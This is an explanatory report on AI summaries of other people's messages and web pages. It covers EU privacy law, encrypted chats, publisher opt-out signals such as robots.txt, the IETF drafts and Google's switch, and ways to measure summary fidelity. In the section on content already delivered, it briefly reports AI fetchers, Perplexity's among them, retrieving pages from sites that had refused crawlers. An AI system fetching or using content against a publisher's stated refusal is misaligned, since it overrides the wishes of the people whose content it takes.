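The original *Thele* complaint was brought on behalf of Google account holders. An outside sender can't turn off a feature in someone else's inbox, so the judge's reason for refusing an injunction would not apply to her. But she would find it even harder to show what the software did with her email, because she can't see the account where it happened. The patient with the bleeding might therefore have a better claim to an injunction than the clinic, but no practical way to prove it.

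### The same email in the European Union

EU law, as written, is stricter about the sender's consent. Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" of communications by anyone other than the users, without the consent of "the users concerned". In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Gmail fell outside the telecoms rules on which the directive relied. A wider definition of electronic communications services has applied since the end of 2020, bringing webmail and messaging apps under Article 5(1).

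The directive doesn't define "the users concerned", but the plural suggests both the patient and the clinic. Europe's data protection authorities took that view in a 2017 opinion, saying that analysing the content of messages should require everyone's consent. They recognised that someone who wanted her own email searched, translated or read aloud would then need permission from everyone who had written to her, so they asked lawmakers to exempt services that a user requests for her own use.

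A provider can argue that it doesn't need the exception because software working for the recipient isn't another person. This argument is convincing if the software runs on the recipient's own phone and nobody else ever has the text, but much weaker if the text goes to the provider's server.

Lawmakers came close to writing the exception. In 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive. The version that member states agreed in 2021 would have let a provider process content for a service that a user requested "for purely individual use", with only that user's consent, provided this didn't adversely affect the rights of others. That wording would have suited a private person who wanted a summary of a friend's email, but it was a weaker fit for the clinic, where a receptionist reads messages for an organisation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it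 would withdraw the proposal, saying that it expected no agreement. The directive therefore still applies through national laws, and providers of server-side summaries have no clear permission to rely on.

The patient's email is personal data about her, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. It exempts individuals acting in a "purely personal or household activity", so a man who has his friend's email summarised at home doesn't break it himself. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such processing, and the clinic can't use the exemption.

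Whoever decides why and how to process the data therefore needs a legal basis under the GDPR. The provider can't rely on a contract to process the patient's data, because its contract is with someone else. It could rely on her consent, but nobody has asked her. The remaining option is legitimate interests, which allows a company to process data without consent if it has a genuine need that the person's own interests don't outweigh. A short-lived summary made for the person she wrote to probably meets this test. Training a model on her email is much harder to justify. She has a right to object to any processing based on legitimate interests, but she can hardly use it if she doesn't know about the processing.

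Under the GDPR, processing health data needs a further justification, and legitimate interests isn't one. The clinic has one because the GDPR allows health data to be processed for medical care, and the provider can rely on it while acting only on the clinic's instructions. If the provider uses the email for its own purposes, it needs its own justification and probably has none. A provider's legal position also worsens in California once it uses messages for its own purposes. If the patient had sent the same news to her sister, a provider summarising the message on its servers would have no clinic's justification to rely on and would be in a weaker legal position.

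The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would help providers less than its publicity might suggest. It would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, except where other EU or national law explicitly requires consent. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent, and the package leaves it unchanged; its changes to the directive mostly concern cookies. The package would also create an exception for health and other sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to remove it. This exception seems meant for stray data in training sets and would fit badly with a summary that has to mention the bleeding. The European Parliament and the member states can amend the Commission's text.

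### Encrypted messages

Suppose the patient does write to her sister, on WhatsApp. The app uses end-to-end encryption, which means her phone scrambles the message and only her sister's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp passes the message on without being able to read it, but a summariser on WhatsApp's servers would ordinarily need the unscrambled text.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) examines what end-to-end encryption rules out. Encryption of this kind guarantees that only the sender and recipient can learn anything about a message's content, including whether it contains a particular word. A provider that kept only a one-line summary would therefore break the guarantee, just as it would by keeping the whole message.

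Encrypted apps usually promise integrity too, meaning that nobody can alter a message in transit without detection. Knodel and colleagues count integrity among the properties that AI features may undermine. If the patient writes "the bleeding hasn't stopped" and her sister's screen shows "Says bleeding has stopped" instead, the sister has in effect received a different message. The encryption worked, because the original arrived intact and the software garbled it afterwards. But people rely on integrity so that they can read what the other person wrote, and a summary that replaces the message defeats that purpose without triggering any of the checks. A summary added alongside the message is less of a problem, since the sister can see the original.

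They recommend that providers process messages on the user's own device where possible. If the text must go elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use it without breaking encryption, and the system should use it solely to fulfil that user's requests. Providers should not train shared models on encrypted messages. A provider whose default lets a third party use message content shouldn't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification.

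They also say that AI features in encrypted apps should generally be off until someone opts in, and they list group consent among the issues a provider must consider. In a family chat of eight people, one member's opt-in exposes what the other seven wrote. Requiring all eight to agree would let any one of them block a blind cousin's reading aid, but requiring only one to agree would ignore the others' preferences.

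WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy, introduced in April 2025, is a setting that applies to a whole chat rather than one person's account. When a participant turns it on, nobody in that chat can export the conversation, automatically save its photos and videos to their phone, or use its messages for WhatsApp's AI features. A patient could turn it on before telling her sister about the bleeding, and her sister would then be unable to use WhatsApp's own summaries in that chat. This is about the closest thing to a working opt-out that ordinary senders have.

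Still, the setting blocks rather little. Her sister can take a screenshot or copy the message into a chatbot. She can also turn the setting off, though the chat shows a notice when anyone changes it, and in groups the administrators can reserve control of it. The setting applies only within WhatsApp, so it doesn't stop her sister's phone from summarising the text of alerts. It also doesn't protect a first message to a stranger unless the sender turns it on before writing.

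### What a provider can do for the sender

Processing messages on the device does the most to protect the sender. If the summary of the patient's email never leaves the receptionist's computer, no outside company has acquired her words, and most of the law described here has little application. The capability test isn't met either, because a provider can't misuse text it never receives. This protection fails if the software quietly sends logs or summaries back. The smaller model on a device is also less accurate, and a sender might reasonably prefer a faithful summary from a server to a garbled one from a phone.

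For providers that need a server, the next best choice is to delete the text as soon as the summary is done. This addresses the complaint common to the Otter and Granola suits, that the company kept other people's words for its own benefit, but the company has still read them. A promise to delete is stronger if the provider puts it in the customer's contract and builds the system so that its own staff can't retrieve messages, because under the capability test merely intending not to look may not help much.

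Summarising only on request helps in a different way. The software processes far fewer messages, each one has already arrived, and the recipient has agreed to have that particular email read. However, senders gain nothing if the recipient requests summaries often, and automatic inbox summaries have none of these advantages.

Of the four, only notice tells the sender anything and can lead to her actual consent, but email is a poor way to give it. Koh's order held that knowing a company can monitor messages is not consent to the monitoring, so a general awareness that mail programs now include AI won't count. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a suit over a Chipotle restaurant's phone line, the caller heard that the call "will be recorded" and argues that this did not disclose that an AI company would use it for its own purposes. A useful notice would name the company and describe what it does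 with the text. Meeting software can give this notice at the start of a call, but an automatic email reply reaches the patient only after she has described the bleeding. The clinic could do better by putting the notice next to the email address on its contact page, with a phone number for anyone who doesn't want their messages summarised.

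## Letting publishers refuse: opt-out signals and their limits

A patient who doesn't want the clinic's mail program to read her message can phone instead. The clinic has less control over the blood-test notice on its website, because any number of firms may fetch and reword it without the clinic learning who they are. It can only attach a preference signal to its pages and hope that the firms' software checks for it. Publishers can choose from several such signals, the oldest of which date from long before AI summaries.

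### The signals publishers already had

A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers may fetch. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically for search engines and, increasingly, for AI developers. A well-behaved crawler checks the file first, but nothing forces it to. The file has traditionally governed only fetching. If a clinic let Google's crawler in so that patients could find it in search results, it couldn't use the file to forbid Google from summarising the page. It could block the crawler to stay out of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results, but patients would then struggle to find the clinic.

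The nosnippet tag, placed in a page's code, is less drastic. It keeps the page's text out of Google's AI Overviews but, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* notes, it also removes the ordinary excerpt under the publisher's link. A related tag, max-snippet, limits the excerpt to a chosen number of characters, and Google applies the same limit to the text its AI Overviews may use. This limit seems a poor option for a sender worried about fidelity, because 200 characters cover about half of the clinic's notice, and a model that works from half a notice can easily miss the part about warfarin.

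Google-Extended is a name that publishers can block in robots.txt as if it were a crawler. Blocking it keeps a site's pages out of training for future Gemini models. It also stops the Gemini app from using them for grounding, which means giving a model retrieved pages while it writes an answer. Blocking it doesn't affect search ranking. However, it doesn't keep pages out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational search, so it was little help to publishers whose complaint was about search.

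Two schemes from 2025 cover more uses. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that lets publishers separately allow or refuse search, training and "ai-input", its term for uses such as grounding. For customers whose robots.txt it manages, Cloudflare added a line that allows search and refuses training. It left ai-input blank because it didn't know what those customers wanted. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo and Medium backed at its launch, lets a publisher link to a licence that can set a fee, such as one for each fetch or each use in an answer.

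| Signal | What it stops if firms obey it | What it misses | Cost to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt ban on a search crawler | Fetching by that crawler | Copies the firm already holds; other crawlers | Most traffic from that search engine |
| nosnippet | Excerpts and AI Overviews | Training of Gemini models | The excerpt under its search link |
| max-snippet | Long excerpts and long AI inputs | Anything under the cap | Shorter excerpts; summaries from partial text |
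| Google-Extended | Gemini training; grounding in the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode | None in search |
| Content Signals | Whichever uses the publisher refuses | Firms that ignore it | Little |
| RSL | Use outside the licence terms | Firms that ignore it | Writing and policing a licence |

### The IETF's attempt at a common vocabulary

A publisher shouldn't have to learn a new signal for every AI firm. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences to agree on one vocabulary for these signals. The group aimed to finish by about August 2025. In November its chairs told an IETF meeting that the "last call", the final check for agreement within the group, had failed, and they moved the target to August 2026.

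The group missed that date as well. The current text is version 08, from September 2026, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. A note at the top warns readers that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus, and it lapses in March 2027 unless someone replaces it. It defines three uses of an "asset", meaning any file or stream of data:

- train-ai: using an asset to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. Training a model purely for a job such as sorting spam doesn't count.
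- ai-use: giving an asset to a generative model as input, "where the asset is not directly provided by the user".
- search: using an asset in an application whose main purpose is to select assets and send users to them. Each result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether it is relevant. Summaries fall outside this category, but translation, transcription and text-to-speech fall within it.

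A publisher can answer y or n for each category, or give no answer, which counts as "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on what software should do when the answer is unknown. The search category overrides the other two, so a search engine may train a model on a page whose publisher has refused training, if it uses the model and its output only for search as the draft defines it.

The ai-use category has been the hardest to settle. Open Future (2026), the think tank where Keller works, describes two positions in the 2025 talks that "proved to be irreconcilable", after which the editors kept a broad category. By December, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, version 05 (Keller and Thomson, 2025), no longer included it and had categories only for search and for producing large "foundation" models. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation, wondered why the group was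 spending so much time on search, which most publishers would allow anyway, and neglecting AI input.

The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that some participants wanted a signal for grounding because AI crawling was replacing search traffic and garbled answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes", were damaging publishers' reputations. Another participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The September text currently favours the publishers' position.

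### Attaching a preference and resolving conflicts

A companion draft from August, by Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, gives publishers two places to put a statement. One is a new line in robots.txt, which can apply to the whole site or to one path. The other is a "Content-Usage" header, a short label that the web server sends along with each page. The clinic's robots.txt might read:

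```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /notices/ train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

This allows crawling and search everywhere and refuses training everywhere. It refuses ai-use only for the notices and leaves that preference unknown for other pages. A page that crawlers may not fetch carries no usage preference, so a publisher can't rely on a usage line to cover a page that another line blocks. A crawler applies the file that was current when it fetched the page, so a new refusal takes effect only after the crawler has fetched both the file and the page again.

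If two statements conflict, software that follows the draft should apply the more restrictive one. If the clinic's robots.txt allows ai-use for a page but its web host adds a header that refuses it, the software should treat ai-use as refused. Under the existing rule for crawling, by contrast, a conflict between "allow" and "disallow" permits the crawl. The new rule protects a refusal from a careless permission elsewhere, but it also lets the web host block a use the clinic allows, and the software often can't tell who made which statement. A contract can still override the signal, so a newspaper can refuse everyone and license its articles to one AI firm.

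A small formatting error can also void all of a publisher's stated preferences. Writing "Search=y" with a capital S, for example, makes the whole line unreadable, so every category becomes unknown.

Following the signal is voluntary. Keller and Thomson write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, and they leave it to law and contract to impose any duty to obey. A provider can implement the standard correctly, read "ai-use=n" and summarise the page anyway. An auditor should check whether the provider follows refusals as well as whether it reads them.

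### One setting, four tools

The clinic might choose "train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y" for its notice because it wants patients to find the page but doesn't want AI systems to learn from or reword it.

A search engine would go against the clinic's wishes if it put its own summary of the notice above the search results. Summaries don't count as search, so permission for search doesn't cover them. This is ai-use because the search engine, not the user, gave the page to a generative model. The engine may still show the link with an excerpt.

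If a patient pastes the notice into a chatbot and asks what it means, the signal doesn't cover the answer, because ai-use excludes text that users supply directly. The chatbot's maker would probably never see the clinic's preference anyway, since the header and the robots.txt file aren't copied with the text. But the training category has no exception for text that users supply, so training on what she pasted would still go against the clinic's stated wish.

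It is unclear whether the clinic's refusal applies when a patient opens the page and asks his browser for a summary. The question in the group's issue 249 is whether "directly provided" includes assets that a user refers to, by web address or otherwise. If it does, the refusal doesn't apply to the browser. If it doesn't, the browser should decline, though the patient could get the same summary by pasting the text into the same model. A rule that depends on that step would do little for the clinic, so a page already on the reader's screen should probably count as directly provided.

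The last tool is a search engine that shows a Polish speaker the notice's link with an excerpt in Polish. The draft allows this, even if a generative model translated the excerpt, because translation counts as search and search overrides ai-use. The December 2025 version would have ruled it out by requiring verbatim excerpts, but about three-quarters of those polled at the April meeting voted to drop the word "verbatim". The permission covers excerpts that help someone decide whether to open the page. It probably doesn't cover a translation of the entire notice, and the draft doesn't mention simplified wording.

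That omission affects the patient with the brain injury. If she selects the notice herself, she has arguably provided it directly. But the December 2025 version listed accessibility among the reasons that could justify ignoring a preference, and version 08 has no such list. In April the group argued over whether to keep the list. Supporters thought it would reassure cautious institutions such as libraries, while an opponent thought the group had no authority to write such policy. *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (Zehta, 2026) proposed a firm exemption for translation and accessibility tools, for any end user and whatever the publisher's preference. That rule would be safer for her, because without it a cautious provider might disable its simplifier on every page that refuses ai-use.

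### Google's switch for AI search

Google built its own control while the IETF group was still debating. In June 2026, under an order from the UK's competition regulator, it began testing a setting in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that everyone had the setting by 31 August.

Google gives site owners a single switch for AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, its mobile feed. According to its help page *Search generative AI control*, every site is included by default. If the owner opts out, Google stops using the site's text to ground those answers and stops linking to the site in them. Google says that opting out doesn't affect the site's ranking elsewhere in search. It doesn't affect AI training either, which Google-Extended governs. Shopping listings and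 adverts have their own settings. The switch also doesn't cover summaries produced by the Gemini app, a browser or a phone.

Owners can set the switch for a whole domain or for a section of it, such as everything under /notices/, and sections follow their parent unless the owner changes them. Owners can't yet set it for individual pages in general, or choose among the AI features. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* that Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association complained about the second limit. A publisher that wants to appear in AI Mode but not in Discover's summaries has to accept both or neither. Google must offer page-level control by 3 March 2027.

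Opting out also doesn't stop Google from answering the question. Google warns that content from other sites will remain and "may appear similar to yours". If the clinic excluded its notice, a patient searching for the blood-test service might get an AI answer drawn from an old directory that still lists Park Road. A small sender with authoritative information might do better to remain included and report errors.

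### What leaving costs

For most of 2026, publishers had to decide whether to opt out without knowing how many readers the AI features sent them. The reports Google launched in June showed only impressions, or how often links to a site appeared. "Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said in Abu-Fadel's account. He expected the missing data to arrive just before Black Friday, when publishers are reluctant to experiment with their traffic.

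On 1 December Google began showing sites worldwide their clicks and click-through rates (the share of impressions that lead to a click) from its AI features. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the release, which also groups users' searches into topics. Google withholds the individual searches for privacy reasons. It said that half of the sites with daily AI impressions get a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall.

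Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, looked at a set of sites the same day and found the opposite on most of them, though he cautions that his sites aren't a fair sample. On most of the publishers' sites in Discover, AI features made up a large share of impressions but a much smaller share of clicks. He also explains why these figures don't settle whether to opt out. A publisher that opts out puts its AI clicks at risk, but some of those readers would come through ordinary links instead, and Google's report can't count the readers who never visited because the AI answer was enough.

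The only published measurement of an actual opt-out seems to be an experiment on one website. Shepard (2026), in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, excluded the site for 28 days and then rejoined. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about a tenth of its total, and they fell to zero within an hour. Google didn't yet report AI clicks, so Shepard compared total clicks with the site opted in and opted out. Shepard estimated that AI features had supplied about 21% of search clicks, and that another 2% came from a "halo effect", in which appearing in the AI answer made people more likely to click the site's ordinary link.

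The 21% is plausible for that site, which Shepard had tuned to win AI citations. The halo effect is harder to believe. From the impressions and click-through rates Shepard gives, the site got roughly 20 to 40 search clicks a day, so 2% is less than one click a day. That is very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation over a month.

Research on AI Overviews themselves has found a much larger effect. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen in which the overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without measurably improving how users rated their searches. Radsch treats this as the evidence that was missing in 2025, when a US judge declined to make Google offer publishers an opt-out. But a publisher can't recover those clicks by opting out alone, because the overview stays at the top of the page, written from competitors' articles and without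 links to the publisher. Publishers on a topic would gain only if enough of them left together, and each has an incentive to wait for the others to leave first.

According to Search Engine Journal, the competition-law researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that an opt-out neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. Davies worked at Google until 2022. Rahul Jain, whose company Noble helps brands appear in AI answers, argues that opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps, because it takes them away from where the readers are. If either argument is right, few publishers should expect to gain from opting out alone.

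News publishers also worry about losing their place in Top Stories, the row of headlines Google shows for topical searches. NewzDash, which tracks news in search results, found that in about one in six US trending news searches with a Top Stories row, the row appeared only inside the AI Overview. The UK figure was slightly higher. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, expects sites that opt out to lose their place in the rows inside AI Overviews. Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash hasn't published its sample sizes. Wilson-Beales adds that Google doesn't say whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks, so a newspaper may not be able to tell what it would lose, even with the new data.

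Google has also discouraged publishers from opting out of AI Overviews by threatening to exclude them from its pilot deals for AI content, according to a claim relayed by Tobitt (2026) in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. If the claim is true, the publishers with the most content to sell have the strongest reason to stay in AI Overviews.

### Content that has already arrived

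All these controls work best against a crawler that visits a site before any reader does. Two of the clinic's three channels, its app and email, are outside the web. Illyes and Thomson leave email to possible future work, and phone alerts carry no preference signal. On the web, robots.txt is meant for crawlers, and an ordinary browser doesn't check it before opening a page. Search Console settings apply only to Google.

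The server sends the Content-Usage header to whoever requests the page, so a browser with a built-in summariser could read it and decline to summarise or, more modestly, refuse to send the text to the provider's server for any purpose beyond the reader's request. But the header is lost when the text is copied, shared or republished. Illyes and Thomson recognise that embedding preferences in the content itself would fix this, but plain text has no standard place to put them. They also mention a registry, a central database that matches content to its owner's wishes.

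A user-triggered fetcher falls between a crawler and a browser. When a user gives a chatbot a web address, or asks a question that needs a particular page, the provider's server fetches the page at that moment. The fetcher could be treated as a crawler, which should obey robots.txt, or as the reader's browser working remotely. By the end of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity had told site owners that these fetches may ignore robots.txt because a user asked for them. Anthropic let sites use robots.txt to block its equivalent, Claude-User.

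In August 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that banned all crawlers, asked Perplexity's AI search engine about them and got detailed answers. Perplexity replied that its software was acting for a user, as a browser does. This reader's-tool argument is fair when a person names a page and wants it summarised. It is weaker when the software chose the page itself to answer a general question, since the reader did not ask to read that publisher. At the IETF's April meeting, a participant worried that people were already pasting web addresses into chatbots to get round publishers' controls.

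A 2025 proposal to the IETF defined "substitutive use" as feeding assets to a trained model whose output summarises or reproduces them. It would exempt an end user who directly summarises something lawfully acquired, but not a search application or bot. This rule would permit the browser summary of the clinic's page. The server-side fetcher would remain in dispute, because a bot fetches the page at the user's request.

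A provider could avoid most of the dispute by using one named fetcher only for pages that users specify and another to gather material for general answers. A publisher could then refuse the second without shutting out its own readers. The provider would also have to keep pages fetched by the first out of training and out of answers to other people.

### Opt-out or opt-in

An opt-out rule treats publishers that state no preference as having agreed, whereas an opt-in rule requires their explicit permission. All of Google's controls are opt-outs. The IETF draft sets neither rule, because it lets whoever reads the signal decide how to treat "unknown". A provider that implements the draft therefore still has to choose a default, and for most of the web that choice will matter more than anything the draft defines, since most sites won't state a preference.

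The argument for opt-in starts with the senders who don't opt out because they don't know they can. A national newspaper has staff who follow Search Console, but the receptionist who updates the clinic's website has probably never heard of ai-use. An opt-out protects senders who are already well equipped, and requires everyone else to find a new setting each time a firm launches a new tool. Creators made a similar complaint about AI training in the UK government's consultation of 2024 and 2025. Most respondents to its online survey wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, and only about 3% backed the government's preferred opt-out. Respondents chose to take part, and many had work to protect, so the survey is good evidence of what creators want but much weaker evidence of what the public wants.

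The argument for opt-out also starts from publishers' silence. Many useful pages belong to people who have died, moved on or lost access, so nobody will ever opt them in. Under an opt-in rule, the remaining sources would be those with a reason to volunteer, such as advertisers and campaigners, and AI answers would probably become less reliable. Readers would also lose access to help with reading. A patient who uses a text simplifier, for example, could use it only on the few sites that allowed it. In *AI Preferences Signaling*, Badii et al. (2025) asked the IETF group to consider people other than publishers, including their access to information.

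Whether "unknown" should mean yes or no depends on the tool. If a reader asks for a summary of the page in front of him, it should mean yes, because he didn't need the clinic's permission. It should mean no when a provider trains a model on the page, since the provider is using the clinic's words for its own ends. Answers in search are more difficult, but an opt-out seems defensible there if it is easy to find, covers each feature separately and doesn't reduce the publisher's ordinary search traffic. Google's control meets the last condition on paper, though the Top Stories problem casts some doubt on it.

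A participant in the IETF's April meeting suggested letting publishers allow generative features on condition that the answer names and links to them. This might suit more senders than a simple yes or no, and many newspapers would presumably accept this option. The draft's y and n values can't express such a condition, although the draft allows later extensions to add conditions.

Opt-out signals can apply to a whole site or to individual pages. A site-wide switch is quick to set and hard to get wrong, and it suits a sender who objects to AI summaries on principle. The clinic needs page-level control, because it would like search engines to summarise its opening hours but quote its medical instructions in full. Page-level control takes more upkeep, and it lets a company withhold an embarrassing product recall while leaving its marketing available to the model. The search engine's operator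 could reduce that risk by showing a plain link to the withheld page.

Page-level control would also let publishers measure the effect of opting out. With the present switch, they can compare a site before and after opting out, as Shepard did, or compare one section with another, but something else may explain either difference. From March 2027, a newspaper could withdraw a random half of its articles for a month and compare their clicks with those of the other half.

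## Setting a fidelity standard and testing against it

Few senders will opt out of AI summaries, so most depend on the summaries being accurate. Before a provider can promise accuracy and an auditor can check that promise, someone must decide which errors count and how often they may happen.

### Seven kinds of error

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, has worked with the BBC to catalogue the ways in which AI assistants get the news wrong. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 38 of them, many to do with finding and citing sources. Software that rewords a message it already has needs a shorter list:

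- Invented fact. In December 2024 Apple's software condensed a BBC alert to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, a murder suspect, was alive, as AppleInsider notes. An invented fact is nearly always material. The exceptions are harmless additions like the definition of warfarin that helped the patient with the brain injury.
- Lost condition or negation. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, describe a prototype that interviews a sender and then answers the recipient's questions. They processed one interview ten times, and a limitation that the sender had mentioned survived in only seven of the runs. A lost condition is material whenever it affects what someone should do.
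- Allegation turned into fact. The programmer Simon Willison records on his blog that Apple's software turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". This is material whenever the message is about an identifiable person.
- Two messages merged. Rafi and his co-authors found that their prototype sometimes credited one research paper with another's findings. On a locked phone, a clinic's notice and a pharmacy's could merge into "Collect prescription from Mill Street". This is material if it sends someone to the wrong place or puts one sender's words under another's name.
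- Wrong speaker. ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about Ukraine's minerals deal, to President Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly attributed it to his economy minister. This is usually material, because who said something is often the news.
- Changed tone. A British union leader spoke of "savage pay cuts", and the AI search engine Perplexity made this "drastic pay reductions". As a paraphrase that would be tolerable. But Perplexity put it in quotation marks under the heading "Key Quotes", which made it a false record of what she said.
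- Overgeneralisation. ChatGPT gave the UK's seven human cases of bird flu as the total for "the UK and Europe". This is material when it draws in people the original left out, as when patients with ordinary blood tests read that they had to fast.

Taken literally, the definition of a material error covers almost any slip, because every wrong word leads the reader to believe something the original didn't support. The toolkit's definition of a significant issue, something which "could materially mislead the user", also leaves unclear which errors are material. For a more usable test, reviewers could imagine a patient who reads only the summary and then sees the original the next day. The error is material if she would wish she had acted differently, or if the summary gave her a worse opinion of somebody than the original justified.

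The part about opinions protects people who are named in a message but never receive it. In one ChatGPT answer, Merseyside Police reopened a murder inquiry after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the police had started while his appeal was still under way. Few readers would act differently because of this error, but it makes the police look slow. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially inaccurate and materially unfair" to them.

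### When to show the original instead

A summariser always has a cheap alternative, which is to show the sender's own words. Models rarely choose it themselves. In the tests behind the toolkit, four AI assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. So the software around the model should make the decision, and it should show the original when:

- the original fits in the space available;
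- the message concerns health, safety or money and contains a word such as "not", "unless" or "only if", or a dose or a deadline, and the software can't confirm that the summary kept it;
- the message accuses an identifiable person of something, or reports an arrest or a death;
- the message doesn't make clear who did what;
- a friend or relative wrote the message, and the recipient hasn't asked for a summary.

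Software can find words such as "not" and "unless" without AI, so part of the testing takes little effort. It will miss some conditions, such as "subject to delivery", which contains none of those words.

The original message can also mislead if the phone cuts it off in the wrong place. "The clinic opens on Monday only if the vaccine arrives" loses its condition if the screen ends after "Monday". When a message is too long to show, the phone should cut it at the end of a sentence or display only "New message from Hillside Clinic".

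### Precision and recall

Researchers who study search engines use two measures that also work for summaries. Both require someone to break a text into claims, meaning statements that could be right or wrong on their own.

- Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports.
- Recall is the share of the source's important claims that the summary keeps.

Suppose a clinic sends this message: "The clinic opens on Monday only if the vaccine arrives. Please keep your appointment. We will send an update on Sunday at 6 pm." The message makes three claims, all important. A patient's phone summarises it as "Clinic closed Monday; update Sunday 6 pm". The message supports only one of the summary's two claims, the one about the update, so precision is 1/2. The summary keeps one of the message's three claims, so recall is 1/3.

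Other alerts for the same notice would score as follows:

| Alert | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic closed Monday; update Sunday 6 pm | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Update Sunday 6 pm | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Clinic open Monday; keep appointment; update Sunday 6 pm | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Monday opening depends on vaccine; keep appointment; update Sunday 6 pm | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Precision and recall don't measure harm. The bare "Update Sunday 6 pm" is unhelpful but won't hurt anyone, yet its recall is no better than that of the alert with the false clinic closure. "Clinic open Monday" has higher recall than the bare update but could send patients to a locked door. A provider should therefore also report the share of summaries that contain at least one material error. For most purposes, the provider should set a limit on that share and use precision and recall to find out why it is too high.

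Recall also depends on who decides which claims are important. A model asked to list the main points of the blood-test notice might well leave out the instruction about warfarin, and a summary that also left it out would then score full recall. It is safer for a person to choose the claims before seeing any summary, and safer still if that person works for the sender.

Providers should also state whether a figure describes claims or whole summaries. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis of AI Overviews, published in November, which found that one claim in nine lacked support in the sources, a precision of about 89%. If an overview makes five claims, and each has an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that all five are supported is (8/9)^5, or about 55%, so about 45% of overviews would contain an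 unsupported claim. In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in the same overviews, which would lower that share. An unsupported claim may also still be true.

### Checking claims automatically

People can't check every summary, so providers also use software to check them. The usual method has four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into separate claims.
2. For each claim, the software finds the passages in the source that bear on it. A short message needs no search.
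3. A second model, or a second request to the same one, labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. The software counts the labels to get precision. To get recall, it runs the comparison the other way, checking each important source claim against the summary.

Google's checker for its simplifier makes both comparisons in a similar way.

Some failures come from how the software splits a message into claims. Suppose it splits the vaccine notice into four claims instead of three by separating "the clinic opens on Monday" from "opening depends on the vaccine". The alert "Clinic open Monday; keep appointment; update Sunday 6 pm" then scores 3/3 on precision and 3/4 on recall, so its false statement is counted only as an omission. The software has to keep each condition in the same claim as the statement it limits.

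Some cheap checkers measure how similar the two texts are instead of labelling claims. They turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested one small model of this kind, MiniLM, on a different task, identifying who wrote blog posts. It got 38.5% right, and still got 36% right after they shuffled the words. A model whose accuracy depends so little on word order can't be relied on to distinguish "the clinic opens only if the vaccine arrives" from "the vaccine arrives only if the clinic opens". Larger models that label claims one by one handle such cases better, but they cost more to run and are harder to fit on a phone.

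A claim can also match its source and still be wrong. In the EBU's tests, Copilot gave the number of NATO members as 30, accurately citing a Canadian article from 2023, but Sweden's accession in 2024 had brought the number to 32. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit from May, sensibly treats source quality and fidelity to sources as separate questions. The same problem can arise with message summaries on phones. If a clinic sends a notice at eight and corrects it at nine, a faithful summary of the first notice will misinform anyone who reads it at ten.

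Checkers must also distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. A checker that made the same mistake would approve the answer. If the same model writes and checks a summary, it is likely to miss its own errors. A model that rewrites "do not skip" as "recommends" will probably accept that wording when it checks. Using a different company's model for the check should help, though models trained on much the same text may make some of the same mistakes.

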